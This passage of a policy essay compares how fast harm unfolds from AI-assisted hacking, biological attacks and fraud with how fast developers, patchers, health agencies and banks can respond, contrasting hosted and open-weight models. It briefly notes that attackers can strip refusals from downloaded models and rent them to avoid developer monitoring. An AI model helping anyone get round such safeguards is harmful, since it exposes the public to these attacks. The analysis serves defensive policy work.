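Others think the debate over restricting access is already moot. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects an underground market in which criminals rent open models to other criminals, so that even attackers without suitable hardware could avoid a developer's monitoring. He also complains that defenders were denied Mythos while attackers could freely download something close to it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes, the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from criminals. This seems right for abilities that open models already have, but it doesn't follow for stronger models, because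 even a four-month delay is longer than the 43 days a typical organization needs to install a patch.

### The cost of hurrying

A patch can break the system it is supposed to protect, so installing every patch immediately is a risky response to faster attacks. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026) describes a week in which outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them.

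The Associated Press found an indirect link to AI, because organizations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has discovered, and hurried changes can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on this kind of patching. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage. The week's events include one failure attributed to hurried patching, but they don't show how common such failures are.

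A company can compare the risks of patching immediately and waiting by calculating the expected cost of each. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of causing a $200,000 outage, which a week of testing would prevent. Installing the patch immediately then has an expected cost of $10,000. If attackers are using the flaw and the company has a 10% chance of a $1 million break-in during that week, waiting has an expected cost of $100,000.

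| What the company knows about the flaw | Expected cost of waiting a week | Expected cost of installing at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are already using it | $100,000 | $10,000 | Install at once |
| Nothing, and attackers use 0.8% of such flaws | $800 | $10,000 | Test first |

With these numbers, installing every patch untested would make sense only if attackers used more than 10% of flaws. Rapid7's figure for that share rose from less than 0.1% in 2022 to 0.8% in 2025, so it would still have to increase more than tenfold. AI might cause such an increase by making exploits easier to produce. Until then, most companies should quickly patch the flaws that attackers are using or seem likely to use, especially on machines that anyone on the internet can reach.

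Waiting for CISA to list a flaw is often too slow, because attacks have already begun by then. According to Abbasi, organizations fixed 12% of cases in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw, and the best of them did so by predicting which flaws attackers would want. A company can also switch off the vulnerable feature while it tests the patch. This may inconvenience customers for a week, but it is usually easier to reverse than a bad update.

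### Verdicts on hacking

The timing test gives different results for different attacks, and hosting a model improves the results for some attacks much more than for others. These results apply to a model that can substantially help a hacker.

| Attack | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Through a flaw with no patch | Fails, unless the developer blocks the work on the exploit | Fails |
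| Through a flaw with a patch | Fails for most organizations, with the same exception | Fails for most organizations |
| Ransomware | Often fails, though the developer may catch the preparation | Usually fails, unless the victim acts on the first alert |
| Long-term espionage | Fails to prevent the first theft but can limit the rest | The same, but without the developer's help |

The developer of a hosted model has to rely mainly on automatic blocking to stop attacks that exploit software flaws, because an attacker may request an exploit only hours before the break-in. Patching by customers remains the main defence against attackers who get past the blocking. For the minority of customers who can patch or switch off a feature within hours, a flaw with a patch often passes the test.

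A developer that hosts its model has another chance to stop ransomware, because it may ban the criminals while they are still writing their tools. Once they are inside a network, the developer can do little except warn the victim, and the warning may arrive after the files are locked. With open weights, victims must rely on their own alarms and backups.

Espionage is the one case where slow detection is still clearly useful. A developer that discovers a spy's account after two weeks can warn every target it finds in the records, possibly months before they would have noticed anything themselves. If the spy runs a private copy of an open model, nobody has such records, so each victim has to detect the intrusion itself.

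If criminals can already download a model that writes equally good exploits, publishing another one is unlikely to change much. Publishing an open model that is clearly better at hacking than any other available to attackers would be much worse, because it would irrevocably give them the means to write new exploits within hours, while typical organizations need 43 days to install a patch.

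## Biological weapons and outbreak detection

Preparing a biological attack may take months, during which an AI developer, a company that makes DNA to order or the police may notice the plan. Once the attacker has exposed people to a contagious disease, it spreads on its own, and doctors and health officials have to catch up with it. Shutting down the AI model at that point would not slow the disease.

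Security companies can study thousands of break-ins a year, but biological attacks are so rare that nobody has comparable records of how fast they unfold. The evidence comes instead from laboratory trials, natural outbreaks and simulations, all of which differ from a real attack.

### The months before an attack

A long preparation gives defenders time, but they don't always use it. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, where a trained virologist, Seiichi Endo, started a biological weapons programme in 1990. The police had about five years to stop the programme, but they didn't arrest Endo until 1995, after the cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The public escaped harm from the cult's biological weapons mainly because the weapons didn't work, and an AI model that could correct its users' mistakes would weaken that protection.

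A developer that hosts its model can sometimes see possible biological weapons work under way. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The wording "could support" is cautious because the same experiment may serve a vaccine or a weapon. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic also caught state-backed research groups. These cases don't show how much suspicious research a host misses.

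Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. Esvelt estimates that secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. In 2022, however, screening was voluntary, and some suppliers had not joined the industry group that practiced it. Esvelt also wants intelligence agencies to watch for contact between people with the necessary skills and extremist groups that would welcome mass death.

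Suppose the developer, the DNA supplier and the police each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a plot in time. One plot in eight then gets past all three. If the plotter runs a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer sees nothing and one plot in four gets through. For only one plot in a thousand to get through, three observers would each have to catch 90% of plots, or two would each have to catch about 97%. The real chances are unknown and probably not independent, since a careful plotter would be harder for everyone to catch.

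The developer's role depends more on blocking than on investigation, because someone planning a six-month plot might need the model for only a few days.

Blocking biology requests also turns away people with good reasons for asking, who far outnumber those with bad ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. A host can loosen or tighten such blocks after release.

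Anthropic also separates its users by offering the same underlying model as two products, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that using Mythos requires 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring. A reviewer who became suspicious near the end of a six-month preparation might see only its last month, unless an earlier alert had led the company to keep more data.

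### How much a model helps

This matters for a release decision only if the model raises someone's chance of success above what books, websites and existing models already allow, an increase researchers call "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real biology laboratory.

In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tks that stood in for the skills needed to make a biological weapon. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

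Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is weak evidence about whether AI helps. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Because the tasks proved much harder than predicted, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

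Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. They succeeded about six days sooner on one basic task, but the researchers found no clear difference in speed on the others. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

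Six days make little difference to a preparation that lasts months. A success rate 1.4 times as high would matter more, because it would mean seven successful attacks instead of five. The trial can't establish whether the true figure is that high. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might help more or less. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them will improve.

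The models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra in its "High" category for biology, which covers models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests. On one, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored 56%, while human experts averaged 22%. OpenAI calls the classification precautionary and says that further laboratory studies may change it. The caution makes sense because the models of 2025 also did well on written tests but gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory.

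OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as "Critical", the category for models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process without a person. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Two months later, it also placed Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

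These conclusions concern models that their developers can still restrict. For open weights, a more relevant judgment is Anthropic's from June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its refusals, so a published model of equal ability might soon be available without safeguards too. The novice trial is not reassuring here, because well-resourced attackers can hire people with laboratory experience, and the users Anthropic caught in September were also scientists.

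### How an epidemic outruns its response

After an attack with a contagious disease, infections grow exponentially until people change their behaviour, officials intervene or the disease runs short of people to infect. If infections double every four days, they double seven times in 28 days, a 128-fold increase. If officials stop the growth eight days sooner, they prevent two of those doublings, and the total is a quarter as large.

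| Day on which growth stops | Infections, starting from 1 | Infections, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 28 | 128 | 12,800 |
| 36 | 512 | 51,200 |

A natural outbreak often begins with one person, but an attacker may infect many at once. Starting with 100 infections instead of one gives the disease a head start of about 27 days. A health service that has contained natural outbreaks with a few days to spare could therefore fail to contain an attack with the same disease.

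Incubation lengthens the delay in detection because newly infected people feel well and don't see a doctor. If symptoms take eight days to appear, only people infected by day 20 will have fallen ill by day 28. In an outbreak that starts with one infection and doubles every four days, that is 32 people out of 128. Even if doctors identified everyone with symptoms, they would miss three-quarters of the infections.

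The faster a disease spreads, the more harm a delay causes. If infections double every two days, they grow about 16,000-fold in 28 days, and acting eight days sooner cuts the total by a factor of 16.

### The 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target is public health's version of the timing test. It gives a country seven days from the first case to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven more days to complete the early steps of a response, such as sending investigators and confirming the disease in a laboratory. In the example above, infections would have multiplied 13-fold by the end of those 15 days, but there would often still be few enough to trace.

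In *From 18 countries to yours* (2025), the 7-1-7 Alliance, which promotes the target, analysed 148 outbreaks in 18 partner countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas.

| Part of the target | Outbreaks that met it |
|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 62% |
| Notification within 1 day | 75% |
| Early response within 7 days | 47% |
| All three | About 28% |

More outbreaks missed the response target than the detection target, so better detection alone would leave many outbreaks growing. The Alliance identified 505 causes of delay, 45% of them in the early response. A shortage of resources held up 30% of outbreak responses, and slow laboratory confirmation affected 27% of outbreaks. Slow confirmation can also delay other parts of the response, because officials may not know which treatment to send or what to tell the public until the laboratory has identified the disease.

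In 28% of outbreaks, health workers were slow to suspect the disease. This is worrying because a deliberate attack could involve a disease that local doctors have never seen. But countries met the whole target more often than average for viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola (42%) and for respiratory diseases (38%). The Alliance attributes this to greater attention and investment, so a frightening disease may get a faster response than a familiar one.

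The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) summarizes newer studies covering 1,680 outbreaks from 2013 to 2025. Thailand accounts for 1,415 of them, so the findings aren't global. Health workers there met the notification target in 95% of outbreaks of dangerous communicable diseases and the response target in 99%, so a well-organized country can respond on time. But no outbreaks in Thai hotels met the full 7-1-7 target. In Zambia, 60% of cholera outbreaks met it, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards.

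The most widespread cause of delay in the newer studies was that patients waited before seeking care, so hospitals could not detect their cases sooner. Researchers reported this in four of the five countries.

Uganda's handling of Ebola has improved with practice. Outbreaks between 2000 and 2022 revealed slow laboratory tests and missed cases in private clinics, and the health authorities worked to fix both problems. Global Health NOW's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread* reports that when Ebola returned in 2025, they detected it in 10 days, three more than the target, and began responding within a day of detecting it. The article presents selected successes, and its author works for Resolve to Save Lives, the organization that developed the target. Uganda's doctors also knew the disease and had fought it several times.

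### Detecting a disease from its genes

An ordinary laboratory test looks for a disease that somebody already suspects. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a disease that nobody thought to test for. *Computational Approaches to Pathogen Detection* (jefftk, 2023) describes four kinds of sequence that software can flag.

- **Dangerous.** The sequence matches a known threat. This requires a list of threats, which would itself be dangerous if someone stole it.
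- **Modified.** Part of the sequence matches a known virus and part does not, which may mean that somebody engineered it. Laboratory errors and natural processes can produce the same pattern.
- **New.** The sequence has never appeared in earlier samples. Standard tools often fail to identify half of the fragments in sewage, so this method needs a much better picture of what is normal.
- **Growing.** The sequence becomes steadily more common from one sample to the next, as a spreading disease would. The software doesn't need to know what the sequence is, but it needs a long run of regular samples.

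The samples can come from individual patients and travellers or from places where many people's waste collects, such as sewers and aircraft toilets. According to Bradshaw in *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats*, wastewater sampling covers many people cheaply, but it dilutes the signal and doesn't identify who is infected. Swabbing costs more per person, but it lets officials find actual cases and trace their contacts. Bradshaw suggests using wastewater for the first alarm and more targeted sampling to follow up.

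Even a good system can't detect an outbreak until enough people are infected. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes an American detection network and estimates from simulations how early it would detect a new respiratory disease. Nasal swabs at 20 airports would reveal the disease before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers, and wastewater from aircraft at six airports would do so before it had infected 0.04%. Laboratories could sequence the swabs within a day and the wastewater within two days.

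The next table converts such shares into time for a country of 100 million people, starting from one infection. It assumes that travellers are as likely to be infected as anyone else, although they might catch a new disease earlier.

| Share infected at detection | People infected | Days if infections double every 4 days | Days if they double every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 15,000 | 55 | 416 |
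| 0.04% | 40,000 | 61 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 66 | 498 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 80 | 598 |

The airport swabs would detect the faster disease after about eight weeks, but if it made people visibly ill within days, hospitals would probably have noticed it long before. Sequencing is much more valuable against a slow disease that spreads for months before anyone looks sick, because doctors have no symptoms to notice. Detecting the slow disease at 0.015% instead of 1% would give about six months more warning, compared with 24 days for the faster one.

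Such a network would be cheap by government standards. Grimm puts the cost at up to $100 million a year, including $44 million for the swabs, $10 million for the aircraft wastewater and $26 million for sequencing samples from patients whose ordinary tests found nothing. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that monitoring wastewater at all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global system could cost tens of millions.

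Existing programmes collect many of the right samples but mostly test them for known diseases. The US wastewater monitoring system covers more than 100 million people, and another American programme collects swabs and wastewater from thousands of international travellers each week. Grimm reports that federal funding for this work covers only targeted tests, leaving metagenomic sequencing largely unfunded. A developer deciding on a release today should therefore not count on the detection times a full network might achieve.

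### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected in 2022 that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to start a pandemic on their own. His paper "Delay, Detect, Defend" proposes three measures that correspond closely to the timing test. Delay lengthens the time to harm, detection shortens the time until someone knows about the outbreak, and defence reduces the damage the disease can do in the meantime.

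Esvelt proposes that governments delay an attack by stopping research that aims to identify viruses capable of causing pandemics, making laboratories insure themselves against catastrophe, and requiring all DNA suppliers to screen orders. Filtering dangerous information from an AI model's training data or blocking it in the model's output serves the same purpose. Esvelt relies on sequencing for detection, especially at airports.

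His plan for defence gives vaccines a smaller role than most governments do. Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus, but testing, making and distributing it takes far longer. Governments have set a goal of 100 days. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of the people in the United States in the 100 days after scientists sequenced it. If infections double every four days, one infection becomes more than 33 million in 100 days.

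Esvelt would rather prevent infection. He proposes comfortable, reliable protective equipment for the about 10% of Americans who keep food, water, power, policing and health care going. He also favours better ventilation and a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air and seems harmless to people. When he wrote, nobody had tested how well this light prevents transmission between people.

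Critics of heavy spending on early detection object that early warning helps little if governments don't act on it. Chinese scientists had identified the new coronavirus by January 7, 2020, but the authorities did not lock down Wuhan until January 23, and the World Health Organization waited until January 30 to declare an international emergency. If infections doubled every four days, they would have multiplied 16-fold by the lockdown and more than 50-fold by the declaration.

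Officials may find a sewage alarm especially easy to ignore because it doesn't identify a sick person. Suppose that sequencing flags a new virus on day 20, and officials need two weeks to confirm it and agree on a response. Doctors notice the first unusual cases on day 30, and seeing sick people persuades the officials within three days. They would then act on day 33 because of the doctors, one day before they would have acted on the sewage alarm.

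Bradshaw answers that detection is worth having even when it comes too late to stamp out a disease. If officials learn of it when one person in 100 has been infected, the other 99 can still protect themselves. This is convincing for a disease that spreads without obvious symptoms, which might otherwise go unnoticed for years. The objection seems right for a fast-moving disease with obvious symptoms, where money might do more good if spent on laboratories, response teams and plans that specify in advance what officials will do after each kind of alarm. Ventilation and germ-killing light also avoid the problem, because they work every day without anyone having to detect an attack or decide how to respond.

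### Verdicts on biology

The form of release makes a difference only during the preparation. These verdicts apply to a model that gives an attacker substantial help.

| Period | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Can pass if the developer blocks the help or recognizes the plot, but not reliably enough for a catastrophe | Passes only if a DNA supplier, the police or another outsider notices |
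| After an attack with a contagious disease | Fails for the first victims, though a fast response can limit the epidemic | The same |
| After an attack with a non-contagious agent | Usually fails for the people exposed, though early treatment may save some | The same |

The harm from an attack that doesn't spread from person to person is easier to bound, but there may be less time to save the victims. If the attack exposes 1,000 people, the number is still 1,000 four weeks later. A contagious disease that began with 1,000 infections and doubled every four days would reach 128,000 in that time. But if treatment for the non-contagious agent works only in the first three days, a response that just met the 7-1-7 target, on day 15, would come too late for everyone exposed. The same response to the contagious disease could still protect most of the population. After a non-contagious attack, investigators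 can also prevent further harm by catching the attacker before a second attempt.

The difference changes the advice about publishing weights little. In both cases the best chance to prevent the harm comes while the attacker is preparing, and once the weights are published, the developer can no longer see the attacker's questions. Outbreak detection isn't yet good enough to make up for that loss. Only 28% of outbreaks met a 15-day target, and sequencing networks are still mostly proposals. A developer who wants to publish a model that is highly capable in biology therefore needs strong evidence that it adds little to what attackers, including trained scientists, can already do. A trial in which novices struggled with 2025 models doesn't provide that evidence.

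## Fraud and impersonation

The harm from fraud is easier to undo than the harm from a biological attack, because a bank can sometimes recover stolen money. The bank's chances depend on how soon the victim notices and how quickly the thief moves the money out of reach. Both times vary widely. A thief may use a stolen card number within minutes, while an investment scam can run for months and a dishonest employee can steal for years.

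### Card payments and late complaints

When a customer pays by card, the bank's software scores the payment for signs of fraud in a fraction of a second and can refuse it before any money moves. For familiar kinds of fraud, the time to detection is therefore close to zero. But the software learns to recognize fraud from past payments, and the bank may not know which of those were fraudulent until customers read their statements and complain, often weeks later.

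Suppose thieves invent a new trick on March 1, and customers take about 30 days to notice and report the charges. If the bank retrained its fraud-detection software on March 20, the training data would include almost three weeks of the new fraud, all of it labelled as legitimate spending, and the software would learn to let the trick through. The bank could leave out the most recent 30 days of data, but then the software would learn nothing about the trick until April.

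Investigators can supply some labels sooner by phoning customers about suspicious payments. However, they mostly check payments that the software has flagged, so they rarely discover types of fraud that it misses. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2018), who worked with more than 75 million real card payments, recommend training one model on the investigators' recent findings and another on the older complaints, then combining the two models' scores. If the bank pools the data instead, the few recent payments have little influence because the old ones far outnumber them.

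A bank that instantly scores every payment for fraud risk could still take a month or more to recognize a new kind of AI-assisted fraud. Instant scoring also works less well when a fraudster persuades customers to send the money themselves. These customers use their own phones and the right passwords, so their payments show fewer signs of fraud than payments made by a thief.

### Thefts that last for years

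*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people stole from or cheated the organizations they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from other employees.

| Time until detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
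| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

This looks like the steady kind of loss, in which each extra month costs about the same. Dividing each median loss by the midpoint of its time range gives roughly $8,000 to $13,000 a month for frauds lasting up to four years, and nearly $15,000 a month for those lasting four to five years.

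Duration alone does not explain the losses, though. Frauds by three or more people cost $324,000 and frauds by one person cost $55,000, even though both lasted a median of 12 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for ordinary employees. If the executives had stolen at a constant pace and been caught after 8 months, the loss would have been about $165,000. Faster detection would have closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between the two groups, and the rest is due to executives stealing faster.

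The same caution applies to methods of detection. Frauds uncovered by surveillance had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those uncovered through the police. Surveillance probably helps, but it may also catch simpler frauds that would have come out early anyway.

An AI model could make such thefts last longer by improving the forgeries that hide them. The fraudster created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and false electronic ones in 28%. The developer of a hosted model would see only a request for an invoice, so a suspicious colleague is more likely than the developer to catch the thief.

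### Freezing a transfer

Someone who has wired money to a fraudster can still recover it if the receiving bank freezes the account before the fraudster empties it. The FBI's procedure for arranging such a freeze is called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. If the case qualifies, an FBI team contacts the receiving bank and requests a freeze. If the money has already moved to a second bank, the team can pursue it there.

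To recover money sent abroad, the FBI works through its overseas offices and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. According to *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), a notice from the American Land Title Association, the transfer had to be worth at least $50,000 and be no more than 72 hours old, and a bank had to have started a recall through SWIFT, the international payments network. The FBI's undated brochure *International Kill Chain Process* mentions thresholds but gives no figures, so these limits may have changed.

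A 72-hour limit that starts with the transfer leaves little time to discover the fraud. If a clerk wires the money at 3 p.m. on a Friday, the deadline is 3 p.m. on Monday, and the company may have had only a few working hours to notice.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* gives the overall results for 2025, and the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives the domestic losses. Subtracting the domestic losses from the overall losses gives the international losses.

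| | Domestic | International | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,574 | 326 | 3,900 |
| Money stolen | $833 million | $331 million | $1,164 million |
| Money frozen | $507 million | $172 million | $679 million |
| Share frozen | 61% | 52% | 58% |

The 58% applies only to cases in which the FBI tried to freeze the money. People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the complaint centre that year, and the frozen money was about 3% of that. Many victims noticed too late, paid in a form that no bank could freeze, or lost too little to qualify.

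Freezing an account can also protect later victims. In March 2025 a senior citizen in Missouri who was buying a property wired over $1.3 million to an account named in a fraudulent email. The FBI had the account frozen and learned that its owner was another victim, whom the fraudsters had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to check the instructions. They were false, and the sending bank recalled the money.

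### The Binance theft

Cryptocurrency can remove this second chance, because nobody can call a bank to cancel a bitcoin or ether payment once the network has confirmed it. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. The dates below come from The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) and Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

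| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer who works on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloads a tampered tool |
| September | A second engineer downloads malicious code after interviews for a job at a company that does not exist |
| October 20 | The attackers take over the systems of two wallet developers |
| October 29, 20:05 UTC | The theft begins |
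| October 29, 21:01 to 21:04 | Two companies freeze about $1.8 billion of the stolen money |
| October 29, 23:56 | The attackers make their last unauthorized transfer |

Binance discovered the June infection, replaced the engineer's computer and changed his passwords. Constantin (2026) explains in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that by then the attackers had learned what he did and who worked with him. Binance did not detect the plot, which continued for more than four months.

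The September interviews included a video call with the supposed chief executive. After that call, the attackers took at least a month to do any damage, and they controlled the developers' systems for the last nine days of that period. The theft itself was much too fast for an unprepared response. In the first four minutes, the attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, worth about $296 million. Binance suspended withdrawals after receiving an alert, but that could not stop every transfer. Staff had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' permissions during the theft.

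Much of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens that companies issue and keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer can block any wallet that holds its tokens. Thirty-seven minutes after the main wave of transfers, Tether froze $971 million, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. By half past midnight, companies had frozen $2.7 billion, or 42% of the total. After the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, companies froze only about 3%, because the thieves had taken almost entirely ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

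Two days later, the XRP was still visible in the attackers' wallet, but it has no issuer that can freeze it. The attackers exchanged about $325 million in stablecoins for ether at a loss of more than 10%, apparently because issuers can freeze stablecoins. According to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the Bybit thieves spread the proceeds over thousands of addresses.

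Freezing the money is also just the first step towards returning it. AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that two weeks after the theft, the US government had court authority over $1.2 billion of the frozen funds. A judge typically decides who has a legitimate claim to such funds.

### Faces, voices and the AI share of fraud

Binance's attackers also used one of the exchange's own AI tools, but nothing in Binance's published account suggests that AI generated the fake chief executive. A related campaign, FaceStealer, did use some AI video. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that North Korean hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in that campaign over 18 months. An FBI agent said it was unclear whether the hackers had used this method against Binance.

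The hackers begin with an account stolen from an earlier victim, such as a Telegram or LinkedIn account, and read the old messages. They then invite one of that victim's contacts to a video meeting, sometimes months later. The target sees several people on the screen, but these are recordings of past victims. In some cases the hackers have added AI-generated video of well-known figures in the industry. They pretend they can't hear the target and offer a "fix", which installs software that lets them steal the target's cryptocurrency. Meanwhile, they record the target's face to use against the next person.

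Preparation may take months, but a single meeting can compromise the target. Each victim gives the attackers new contacts and video, so the campaign can grow exponentially. Many of the faces were real recordings, so blocking AI-generated video would have stopped only part of the campaign.

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud | Losses with a reported link to AI | All reported losses | AI share |
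|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Fake jobs and applicants | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Business email fraud | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

These figures depend on victims recognizing the AI. Someone who believes a cloned voice was their grandson's, or that a chatbot's messages came from a person, has no reason to mention AI in a complaint. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realize how much AI was involved. It points to the gap between the $632 million and the total for all such scams, but the gap alone is weak evidence, because fraudsters ran the same scams before they had AI.

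The $893 million therefore probably understates losses from fraud that involved AI. It could still overstate the losses that AI added, because some of these victims would have lost their money anyway to a human caller or a handwritten script.

### Buying time with a hold

Banks and companies can lengthen the time to harm by delaying payments. A clone of a manager's voice might persuade a clerk to send money at 3 p.m. on a Friday, and the clerk might not mention it to the real manager until 10 a.m. on Monday, 67 hours later. By then an instant payment would have gone through, and a 24-hour hold would have released the money on Saturday. A hold until the end of the next working day would leave time to stop the payment. The clerk could also prevent the loss without a hold by first calling the manager back on a known number, which takes five minutes.

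A hold's effectiveness depends on how soon victims discover the fraud. The table uses an assumed exponential distribution of discovery times, with invented averages of 3 days for an impersonation and 90 days for an investment scam.

| Length of hold | Impersonations discovered in time | Investment scams discovered in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 28% | 1% |
| 3 days | 63% | 3% |
| 7 days | 90% | 7% |

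A week's delay would stop most of the impersonations but hardly any of the investment scams. In an investment scam, the fraudster shows the victim false profits on a fake trading site and encourages larger and larger payments. Victims often discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw their money. If a bank holds the payment and asks the customer to confirm it, the customer may say that everything is fine.

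Fraud victims often need someone else to tell them that they are being cheated. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI and the US Secret Service look for people who are paying into cryptocurrency investment scams and warn them. They reached 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom had not known that they were being cheated. One was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved $226 million, or about $60,000 per person. That estimate depends on guesses about what people would otherwise have paid, but a warning probably does help someone who is still sending money.

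The evidence for holding payments comes mostly from individual cases and comparisons. In August 2025, homebuyers wired $449,000 to a fraudster. Their lawyers couldn't reach the receiving bank, but when the FBI's team contacted it, the full amount was still on hold in the account. The Binance theft allows a rough comparison within a single crime, because companies could freeze much of the money in stablecoins but almost none of the bitcoin and ether. Both cases are good evidence that stopping the money works. They can't show how many frauds a routine hold on suspicious payments would prevent, and some fraudsters would respond by coaching victims to wait or by asking for cryptocurrency.

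Holds also inconvenience honest customers, and a late payment can cause someone to lose a house. It therefore makes sense to hold only unusual payments, such as a large first transfer to a new account. Since October 2024, British law has allowed a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud to delay a payment for up to four business days.

In the same month, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to look for fraud before the money leaves. But a refund only moves the loss from the customer to the banks. Binance also promised to cover its customers' losses, but the thieves still have billions of dollars.

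### Verdicts on fraud

These verdicts apply to a model that substantially helps a fraudster.

| Fraud | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quick impersonation, paid by bank transfer | Passes if a call-back, a hold or a fast report stops the money. Otherwise fails, unless the developer blocks the request | The same, but without the developer's blocking |
| Quick impersonation, paid in bitcoin or ether | Fails, unless the developer blocks the request | Fails |
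| Slow investment scam | Usually fails for the first payments, but the developer, a bank or the police may prevent later ones | The same, but without the developer's help |

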